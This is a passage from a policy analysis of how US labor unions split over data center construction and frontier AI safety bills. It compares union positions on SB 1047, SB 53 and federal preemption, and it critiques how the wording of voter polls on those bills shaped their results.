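On the other side, Obernolte and Trahan showed in July that they would leave workplace and discrimination laws to the states in return for one national rule on catastrophic risk. The White House may want more. Its March framework called for preempting burdensome state laws in general and for creating no new rulemaking body, while the FRONTIER Act would create a new Commerce Department official with power to write rules. But Trump moved toward oversight in June, when he ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claimed that his administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The FRONTIER Act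 would limit that kind of intervention by making its emergency orders the only lawful way for federal officials to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The easiest compromise to imagine would combine a federal frontier law at least as strict as New York's and Illinois's with national limits on automated firing and surveillance, and let states add to the workplace rules. It would come closer to the coalition's demands than either of the 2026 proposals, but the AFL-CIO would still have to accept a federal ceiling on state frontier laws. Republicans and business groups would probably resist the workplace half, since the California Chamber of Commerce fought even the much-reduced SB 947. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current session in early January unless Congress acts first. Trahan would then have to reintroduce it and could rewrite the preemption clause.

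## Whether union interests in the AI industry limit the alliance

Unions will have more say over a new federal frontier AI law in 2027 if they stay mostly united, as they were against preemption. But they are divided over the data centers where companies train and run AI models. Some union members build data centers for a living, while others fear that AI will replace them. Mills Rodrigo (2026) argued in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that this division has kept labor from leading the opposition to AI, because its top leaders don't want to antagonize some of their most powerful unions.

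That argument is about resisting the AI industry in general, which goes much further than supporting a frontier bill. An electrician can want OpenAI to build as many data centers as possible and also to publish a safety plan. A split over construction therefore doesn't prove that unions held back on frontier bills or preemption.

### Why construction unions want data centers

Construction workers can earn high hourly pay, but each job ends and they need another. Data centers supplied much of the new work in 2026. Without them, private spending on nonresidential construction in June would have been nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo. Data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction that month.

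The boom also helps unions grow. Apprentice electricians learn mostly through paid work alongside experienced ones, so a union local can admit only as many apprentices as its contractors can employ. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centers in Northern Virginia, and its members are working far more hours.

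In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus in Michigan. In a typical project labor agreement, unions and contractors agree on wages, hiring and how to resolve disputes for a whole site before work starts. The unions usually promise not to strike, and the developer gets a reliable supply of skilled workers.

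Construction unions have fought state and national proposals to pause data center construction. Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, argued in a New York Times opinion article in August that people who want to keep banking online, streaming movies and using chatbots should support the data centers that make these things possible.

Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), answered in The Guardian that labor must unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Many office workers do work that AI companies hope to automate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. If he is even partly right, labor as a whole could lose far more from AI than construction workers gain.

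But an electricians' local can't save those office jobs by refusing to build a data center. A nonunion contractor could build it instead, and the local would lose its apprentices. Turner's strategy needs nearly all the construction unions to join, and each has a strong reason not to.

### The permitting law of December 2026

The split reached Congress with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it on November 19, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, and President Trump promised to sign it. The act speeds up permits for power lines, solar farms and pipelines, narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for an administration to revoke a permit. It does not address the safety of frontier models, but it matters to the AI industry because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening data centers (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone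 legislation to super charge data center growth*).

The building trades strongly supported the law, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on the climate blog Hill Heat. The main nurses' union, the National Education Association and several public-employee unions opposed it, as did the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents West Coast dockworkers, and the Association of Flight Attendants.

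Their reasons varied. The ILWU accepted the need for efficient permitting but objected to faster environmental reviews, less time for public comment and data centers on public land. It also complained that when an agency broke the rules on environmental review, courts could no longer halt the project for that reason alone while the agency corrected its mistake. Like the building trades, public-employee unions were protecting jobs, since Johnson expected the law to threaten tens of thousands of federal workers.

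Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, came closest to making the fight over the bill about AI. She told House members that voters distrusted AI companies and wanted a say in where those companies build. She asked the next Congress to write a stronger bill with federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment, plus local negotiations over each project. The AI Now Institute, a research group that had earlier criticized AI licensing, went further. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the industry that would override the few powers local, state and tribal governments have over it.

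Neither Nelson nor the ILWU mentioned what a frontier model might do. The law is therefore good evidence that unions are divided over AI construction, but almost no evidence of whether they would support safety rules for developers.

The House vote does show what can happen when labor splits. Most Democrats voted no, but 46 voted yes. If those 46 had switched, the bill would have failed, 203 to 222. They may have had other reasons for voting yes, such as the law's help for wind and solar power, but they could also cite the building trades' support. By contrast, no House Democrat voted for the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium.

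### The teachers' union as partner and critic

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has no construction jobs at stake, but it takes money from AI companies. In July 2025 it launched the National Academy for AI Instruction, which aims to train 400,000 educators. The academy's budget is $23 million over five years, with $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site is generally hostile to union leaders.

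Some members were uneasy about the academy. In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two chapter leaders in New York City's teachers' union saw potential in the academy but complained that ordinary members had little say in how it began. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes similar resistance from rank-and-file workers to other union leaders who had embraced AI.

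The AFT has since become more critical of AI in schools. In the summer of 2025 it wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies. By May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, was calling for restrictions on AI tools for students, as Sparks (2026) reported. In September the AFT and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools, which AFT (2026) described as "legally enforceable". The World Socialist Web Site objected that the standard leaves out general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, protects a school district only if the district asks, and expires in two years. If these objections are correct, the standard is weaker than the union's description suggests. It also mostly concerns student data and classroom use, so it doesn't replace a frontier law.

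Weingarten turned to catastrophic risk in her September 20 column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), which asked officials to act immediately to make safety as important as innovation. She wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Neither she nor Nelson had mentioned such dangers in June, when they answered "Hard no" to the federal preemption draft.

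Five days before the column came out, Weingarten appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, as did AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. At the event, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas progressive, called for an end to the AI arms race, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

Weingarten (2026) made more specific demands on December 1 in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*. She called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks until there are enforceable, independently verified safeguards, and for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify themselves to become more capable. Her pause goes further than SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills, which would have let a developer train a powerful model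 if it took precautions. She published the call in her own newsletter, but the AFT also issued a news release about it, which Targeted News Service carried.

The companies do not seem to have bought the union's silence on catastrophic risk. The academy's three funders all develop AI models, and a pause could cost them far more than $23 million. Weingarten still defends the academy and says she doesn't want to abandon companies that accept binding safeguards. The partnership may have softened her position on other questions. She said over the summer that the AFT did not support a national moratorium on data center construction, although she had appeared at the event where Sanders introduced a bill for one. But she could also have been avoiding a fight with the building trades.

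Union members have another stake in AI through their retirement savings. Mills Rodrigo argued that workers' financial futures now depend heavily on the industry's success, which could make unions reluctant to attack it. Weingarten drew the opposite conclusion. In a letter that AFT (2026) announced on September 15, she asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the industry's debt-funded expansion because a collapse could damage members' pensions.

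### Which unions signed anyway

If a stake in the AI industry kept unions out of the alliance, unions that gain from AI would not back the frontier bills or sign the preemption letters, and other unions would be more willing to do so. The table compares seven unions. A dash means the union has no known position of its own.

| Union | Gain from the AI industry | SB 1047 and SB 53 | Federal preemption | 2026 permitting law |
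|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | Construction work | Supported both | Signed the June 2025 letter | Building trades in favor |
| IBEW (electricians) | Construction work | Not on record | AFL-CIO opposed it for its affiliates | Building trades in favor |
| AFT | Money for its academy | Not on record | Signed letters in 2025 and 2026 | – |
| SEIU | None known | Supported both | Signed letters in 2025 and 2026 | – |
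| Flight attendants | None known | Not on record | Rejected the 2026 draft | Opposed |
| Nurses | None known | Not on record | AFL-CIO opposed it for its affiliates | Opposed |
| Dockworkers (ILWU) | None known | Not on record | – | Opposed |

The Iron Workers are the clearest counterexample. They endorsed SB 1047 before any other union did, then backed SB 53 and signed the June 2025 letter against the moratorium. By 2025 the data center boom was well under way, so they must have known what their members stood to gain from it.

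The electricians fit the theory better, since they are absent from both California registers. But so are the nurses, flight attendants and dockworkers, who opposed the permitting law and had no construction jobs to protect. The AFT's California affiliate is absent too, and the academy can't be the reason the affiliate stayed out of the SB 1047 campaign, because the academy didn't exist until July 2025, more than nine months after the veto. Most unions stayed out of the fights over the frontier bills, whether or not they had a stake in the industry. A more likely explanation is that they prioritized bills on issues like firing, surveillance and staffing.

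The theory that union interests in the AI industry limit the alliance fits the preemption fight even less well. Shuler's November 2025 letter opposed preemption on behalf of 64 unions, and the AFL-CIO's affiliates include most of the construction unions. The AFT signed another letter against it that December, five months after launching its academy. When Trump issued his order against state AI laws that month, Weingarten called it "outrageous and likely illegal", according to AFT. She added that people should use AI as a tool, so she evidently saw no conflict between working with the companies and defending state laws.

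One document offers slight support for the theory. The Economic Policy Institute's list of signers of labor's spring 2026 letter to Congress doesn't include the electricians, Iron Workers or Laborers. But it doesn't include the Machinists either, and they don't depend on building data centers. The AFL-CIO also signed as a federation, so the construction unions may have been content to leave the letter to it.

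Construction unions could support SB 53 because it posed almost no threat to their members' work. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what the country spent on data centers every seven minutes at July's rate. Its requirements for safety plans and incident reports don't prevent construction. Opposing federal preemption also poses little threat to that work, because a state can regulate hiring software and still approve construction projects.

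A pause like the one Weingarten wants, by contrast, would give companies less reason to build enormous new data centers for training, though they would still need data centers to run existing models. Construction unions that have fought moratoriums on data centers would probably fight such a pause too. Safety advocates may therefore keep the Iron Workers' support for disclosure rules and audits but lose it if they try to stop training.

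Congress could also give construction unions a reason to break with the AFL-CIO by pairing federal preemption with faster permits or guarantees of union labor on data centers. The 2026 permitting law left state frontier laws alone. A bill that included such a pairing would test the unions' commitment to state AI laws much more than the 2025 letters did, because defending those laws then didn't require them to give up any work.

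## What Democratic voters and union households say

When Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson rejected the Great American AI Act in June 2026, they pointed to polls in which "overwhelming majorities" of Americans called AI regulation urgent, according to AFT. But the bill also regulated AI, so those polls can't show which side voters would have taken. Polls on specific proposals are more useful, and they show that most Democrats support a frontier bill once a pollster has described it and that most voters dislike the idea of stopping states from regulating AI. There is much less evidence about union households.

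### The polls on SB 1047

After Newsom's veto, the sponsors of SB 1047 said that "77% of California voters" supported the bill, a figure from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Respondents were told that companies building the most powerful new AI systems would have to test them for safety before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or be held accountable by the attorney general. Eighty-two percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans supported the proposal.

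The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicized a very different result that August. In Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 28 percent supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. These respondents read that the bill would create a new state agency, that small start-ups might owe "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected jobs to leave California. They had already read in an earlier question that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

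The American Prospect, which obtained the poll questions, reported that the Chamber gave its result to a Politico newsletter before publishing them. Senator Scott Wiener called the main question a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring." The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill. Wiener was closer to the truth, because the bill's $100 million threshold exempted small start-ups. Eleven million jobs would also equal almost two-thirds of California's current wage and salary jobs.

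The sponsors' question was more accurate but left out every objection. Few people will oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons if the question doesn't mention possible drawbacks.

Other polls gave respondents both sides' arguments, including several by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors stricter regulation. In AIPI's July *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), respondents heard about cyberattacks and biological weapons but also about red tape and harm to small developers. Support for the bill was 59 percent overall and 71 percent among Democrats. The next month, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported support of 65 percent overall and 72 percent among Democrats.

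The fairest wording is in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of the bill. Their question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave opponents' warning that the bill could hurt open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, followed by supporters' warning about dangerous uses. Support was 62 percent.

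| Dates in 2024 | Sponsor | Respondents | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | For | 77% | Not published | 82% |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both | 59% | 20% | 71% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Against | 28% | 46% | Not published |
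| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | For | 78% | 12% | Not published |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Both | 62% | 25% | 68% |

The national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), used almost the same description as the sponsors' May poll and got almost the same result. The slightly higher number in the headline of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) comes from a second question, about whether Newsom should sign the bill, that had no "not sure" option.

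### How much the wording mattered

Support for the same bill ranged from 28 to 78 percent, far too wide a gap for sampling error to explain. The results from balanced questions fall in between, though closer to the supporters' number. The polls also differed in dates, samples and answer options, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap. For example, the Chamber's poll let people choose "neutral", and 26 percent did.

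A pollster could settle how much the wording mattered by randomly assigning each respondent one version of the question. With 500 people per version, a difference of more than about 6 points would be unlikely to be chance. Neither side seems to have tried this on SB 1047, although it would have cost little more than an ordinary poll.

In the poll that Colson and Ball designed, support shrank as people heard more. Among Democrats, 68 percent supported the bill at first. After hearing a fuller set of arguments, 61 percent agreed more with its supporters. When the question named people and groups on each side, 50 percent agreed more with the supporters and 32 percent with the opponents. The named supporters included SEIU California and Elon Musk, and the opponents included Nancy Pelosi. Many Democrats probably trusted Pelosi more than Musk, so this result can't show how much a union's endorsement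 mattered.

Opinions were also weakly held. In the July poll, 71 percent of Democrats supported SB 1047, but only 56 percent wanted their own legislators to vote for it, and the share who weren't sure rose from 19 percent on the first question to 34 percent on the second. Many people had probably never heard of the bill before the interview. They were least familiar with the public computing platform, the part that mattered most to Economic Security California Action. It had 54 percent support, with 35 percent unsure, compared with 73 percent support for an emergency shutdown capability.

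### SB 53, the RAISE Act and similar bills

Pollsters gave less attention to SB 53 than to SB 1047. In the survey closest to SB 53 in time and subject, YouGov interviewed 1,601 California adults for Carnegie California (2025) between June 27 and July 24, 2025. Californians thought the government should make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, with little difference between the parties. The plan resembles the safety framework that Wiener added to SB 53 while the survey was under way. The testing requirement goes further than anything in the bill.

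In a July 2026 Massachusetts poll about duties much like SB 53's, respondents generally supported nine steps, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protecting employees who report dangers, and imposing penalties of up to $1 million per violation (GBH, *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations*, 2026).

The main poll on the RAISE Act is by Beacon Research, which interviewed 1,002 registered New York voters online from May 15 to 20, 2025. The firm's head reported in Shelter (2025), *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges*, that 84 percent supported the bill, including 87 percent of Democrats, and 8 percent opposed it. The article is sponsored content, but it doesn't name the sponsor or give the exact question. It describes the bill as requiring tests and "reasonable safeguards", much as SB 1047's sponsors had described their bill, and mentions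 no drawbacks.

The breakdown by race is also odd. Support was 90 percent among white voters, 97 percent among Black voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters. These could average 84 percent only if Hispanic voters made up more than half the sample or some other group was much less supportive. The poll is reasonable evidence that New York Democrats liked the idea of the bill, but the 84 percent is probably too high for the same reason the 77 percent was. The poll also doesn't measure support for the weaker law that Hochul negotiated that December.

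### Preemption

Each side's pollsters in the preemption fight found majority support for its position in 2025 because they asked different questions. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans* (2025) reported that 75 percent of voters in a Morning Consult poll wanted a single national AI policy. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59 percent opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill. Among Republicans, 50 percent opposed the ban and 31 percent supported it, so opposition among everyone else must have been above 59 percent.

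These results are compatible, because the ban included no national policy. In Common Sense Media's poll of 1,022 voters, 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

The SB 1047 polls show the same effect. Rosenblatt asked whether AI safety policy was "best addressed" at the federal or the state level, and likely voters in California preferred the federal level by 51 to 25 percent. A month later, Colson and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead, while 34 percent wanted only the federal government to regulate. The second question is closer to the choice legislators faced.

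Opposition was just as strong when Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the defense bill. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57 percent of Americans opposed the attempt and 19 percent supported it, according to EIN Presswire (2025). Some opponents may have objected mainly to using the defense bill to do it.

The 2026 proposals are harder to judge because they combined preemption with new federal duties. The Tech Oversight Project, an opponent of the Great American AI Act, announced in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) that wide majorities in both sponsors' districts, one of them Democratic, opposed weakening protection against catastrophic risk. Most people would oppose weakening a protection, so a fairer question would also have mentioned the draft's outside audits.

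### General worry and how much it counts

Worry about AI is broader than support for any of these laws. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters in September wanted the government to regulate AI, and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. But someone with these views could favor SB 53, the FRONTIER Act that would displace it, or the pause that Weingarten wants.

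Democrats distrust AI companies the most, though distrust is high among other voters too. Common Dreams reported that in a Demand Progress poll of 2,257 likely voters, only 8 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety". This supports the argument against corporate power that Economic Security California Action and several union leaders used to back the frontier bills.

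Voters also say they want stricter rules than the states have passed. A Republican pollster surveyed about 500 likely voters each in Iowa and Ohio in October 2026. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at least 85 percent in each state supported government safety testing before companies deploy AI. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires such testing. The polling memo doesn't identify who paid for the survey.

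Whether voters would act on these views is less certain. More than seven in ten respondents in Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures, and 64 percent in Beacon's New York poll said something similar about the RAISE Act. AIPI's July 2024 poll is more believable because it offered a third answer, that a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to the respondent's vote. Forty-seven percent of all respondents, and 42 percent of Democrats, chose that answer.

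Even that probably overstates the bill's importance, because respondents didn't have to weigh it against prices or health care. AIPI acknowledged in 2024 that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Concern has grown since then, but a good test would have voters rank AI against other issues.

### Why union households are hard to measure

None of the published summaries of the SB 1047 and RAISE Act polls gives a result for union households, possibly in part because an ordinary sample includes too few of them. A simple random sample of 800 people has a margin of error of up to about 3.5 percentage points. If 100 of them live in union households, the margin for that group is up to about 9.8 points, so a result of 60 percent would be consistent with actual support anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent.

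In YouGov's *Labor Unions* (2024), a national sample of adult citizens, 7 percent belonged to a union and another 9 percent lived with a member. At those rates, a poll of 800 would include 128 people from union households, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points, but only 56 members, with a margin of 13. Weighting, which corrects for groups that are over- or underrepresented, usually widens these margins. AIPI's July sample of 1,000 had a stated margin of 5.2 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 355 people.

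The problem is worse when comparing electricians with nurses. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025), a Harvard study, warned that treating union members as one bloc can hide important differences between unions and sectors. The study surveyed 3,000 workers, both union members and others, to get usable samples from the major unions.

Statewide majorities don't show whether most voters in union households supported a bill. Suppose 16 percent of likely California voters live in union households and only 30 percent of those voters supported SB 1047. If 68 percent of everyone else supported it, total support would still be the 62 percent that Colson and Ball found.

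The AFL-CIO has paid for a poll with a larger union sample. David Binder Research, which also ran the 77 percent poll, surveyed 1,164 registered voters for the federation in mid-April 2026. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reported that they included an oversample of 364 union members, which would lower the margin of error for that group to about 5 points. Among all respondents, 95 percent wanted a human to make the final decision on matters affecting individual workers, and 94 percent wanted employers to tell workers when AI was monitoring them.

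AFL-CIO's *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda* gives only one result for union households: they see AI about equally as an issue of privacy and of freedom. The release and People's World's account cover workplace protections and trust in unions, but neither mentions a question on frontier bills or preemption. Many of the questions also share the 77 percent poll's flaw of asking about appealing principles without mentioning drawbacks.

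### Whether leaders and members agree

Union leaders almost certainly agree with their members on workplace AI, because support for human decision-making was so high in the AFL-CIO's survey. If union households made up 16 percent of the weighted sample, 69 percent of them would have supported it even if everyone who didn't lived in a union household.

The unions that endorsed the frontier AI bill SB 1047 were in line with Democratic voters, unlike the House Democrats who opposed it. Nobody has shown whether the unions' members agreed. Most unions took no public position, so in that sense they lagged behind Democratic voters, though many of those voters had only just heard of the bill.

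After hearing more about SB 1047's provisions, 82 percent of Black voters and 83 percent of Latino voters in the May 2024 poll supported it. These subgroups were small too. If 50 of the 800 respondents were Black, the margin of error for them would be about 14 points. Still, the poll provides no evidence that the civil-rights groups that stayed out did so because the communities they represent disliked the bill.

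Most voters shared labor's opposition to the 2025 moratorium. It is harder to tell whether they shared its opposition to the narrower 2026 draft, because the public polling on that draft came from an opponent. Weingarten's call to pause the riskiest frontier systems goes further than anything in these polls, and may go well beyond what the teachers she represents would support. A majority thinks AI is moving too fast, but that doesn't necessarily mean a majority would support stopping part of it.

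Stanciuc reported in October that the AFL-CIO is writing its own AI bill. The federation could fairly cheaply survey another few hundred union members, give them the arguments for and against, and ask whether they would accept a federal ceiling on state frontier AI laws in exchange for national limits on automated firing.
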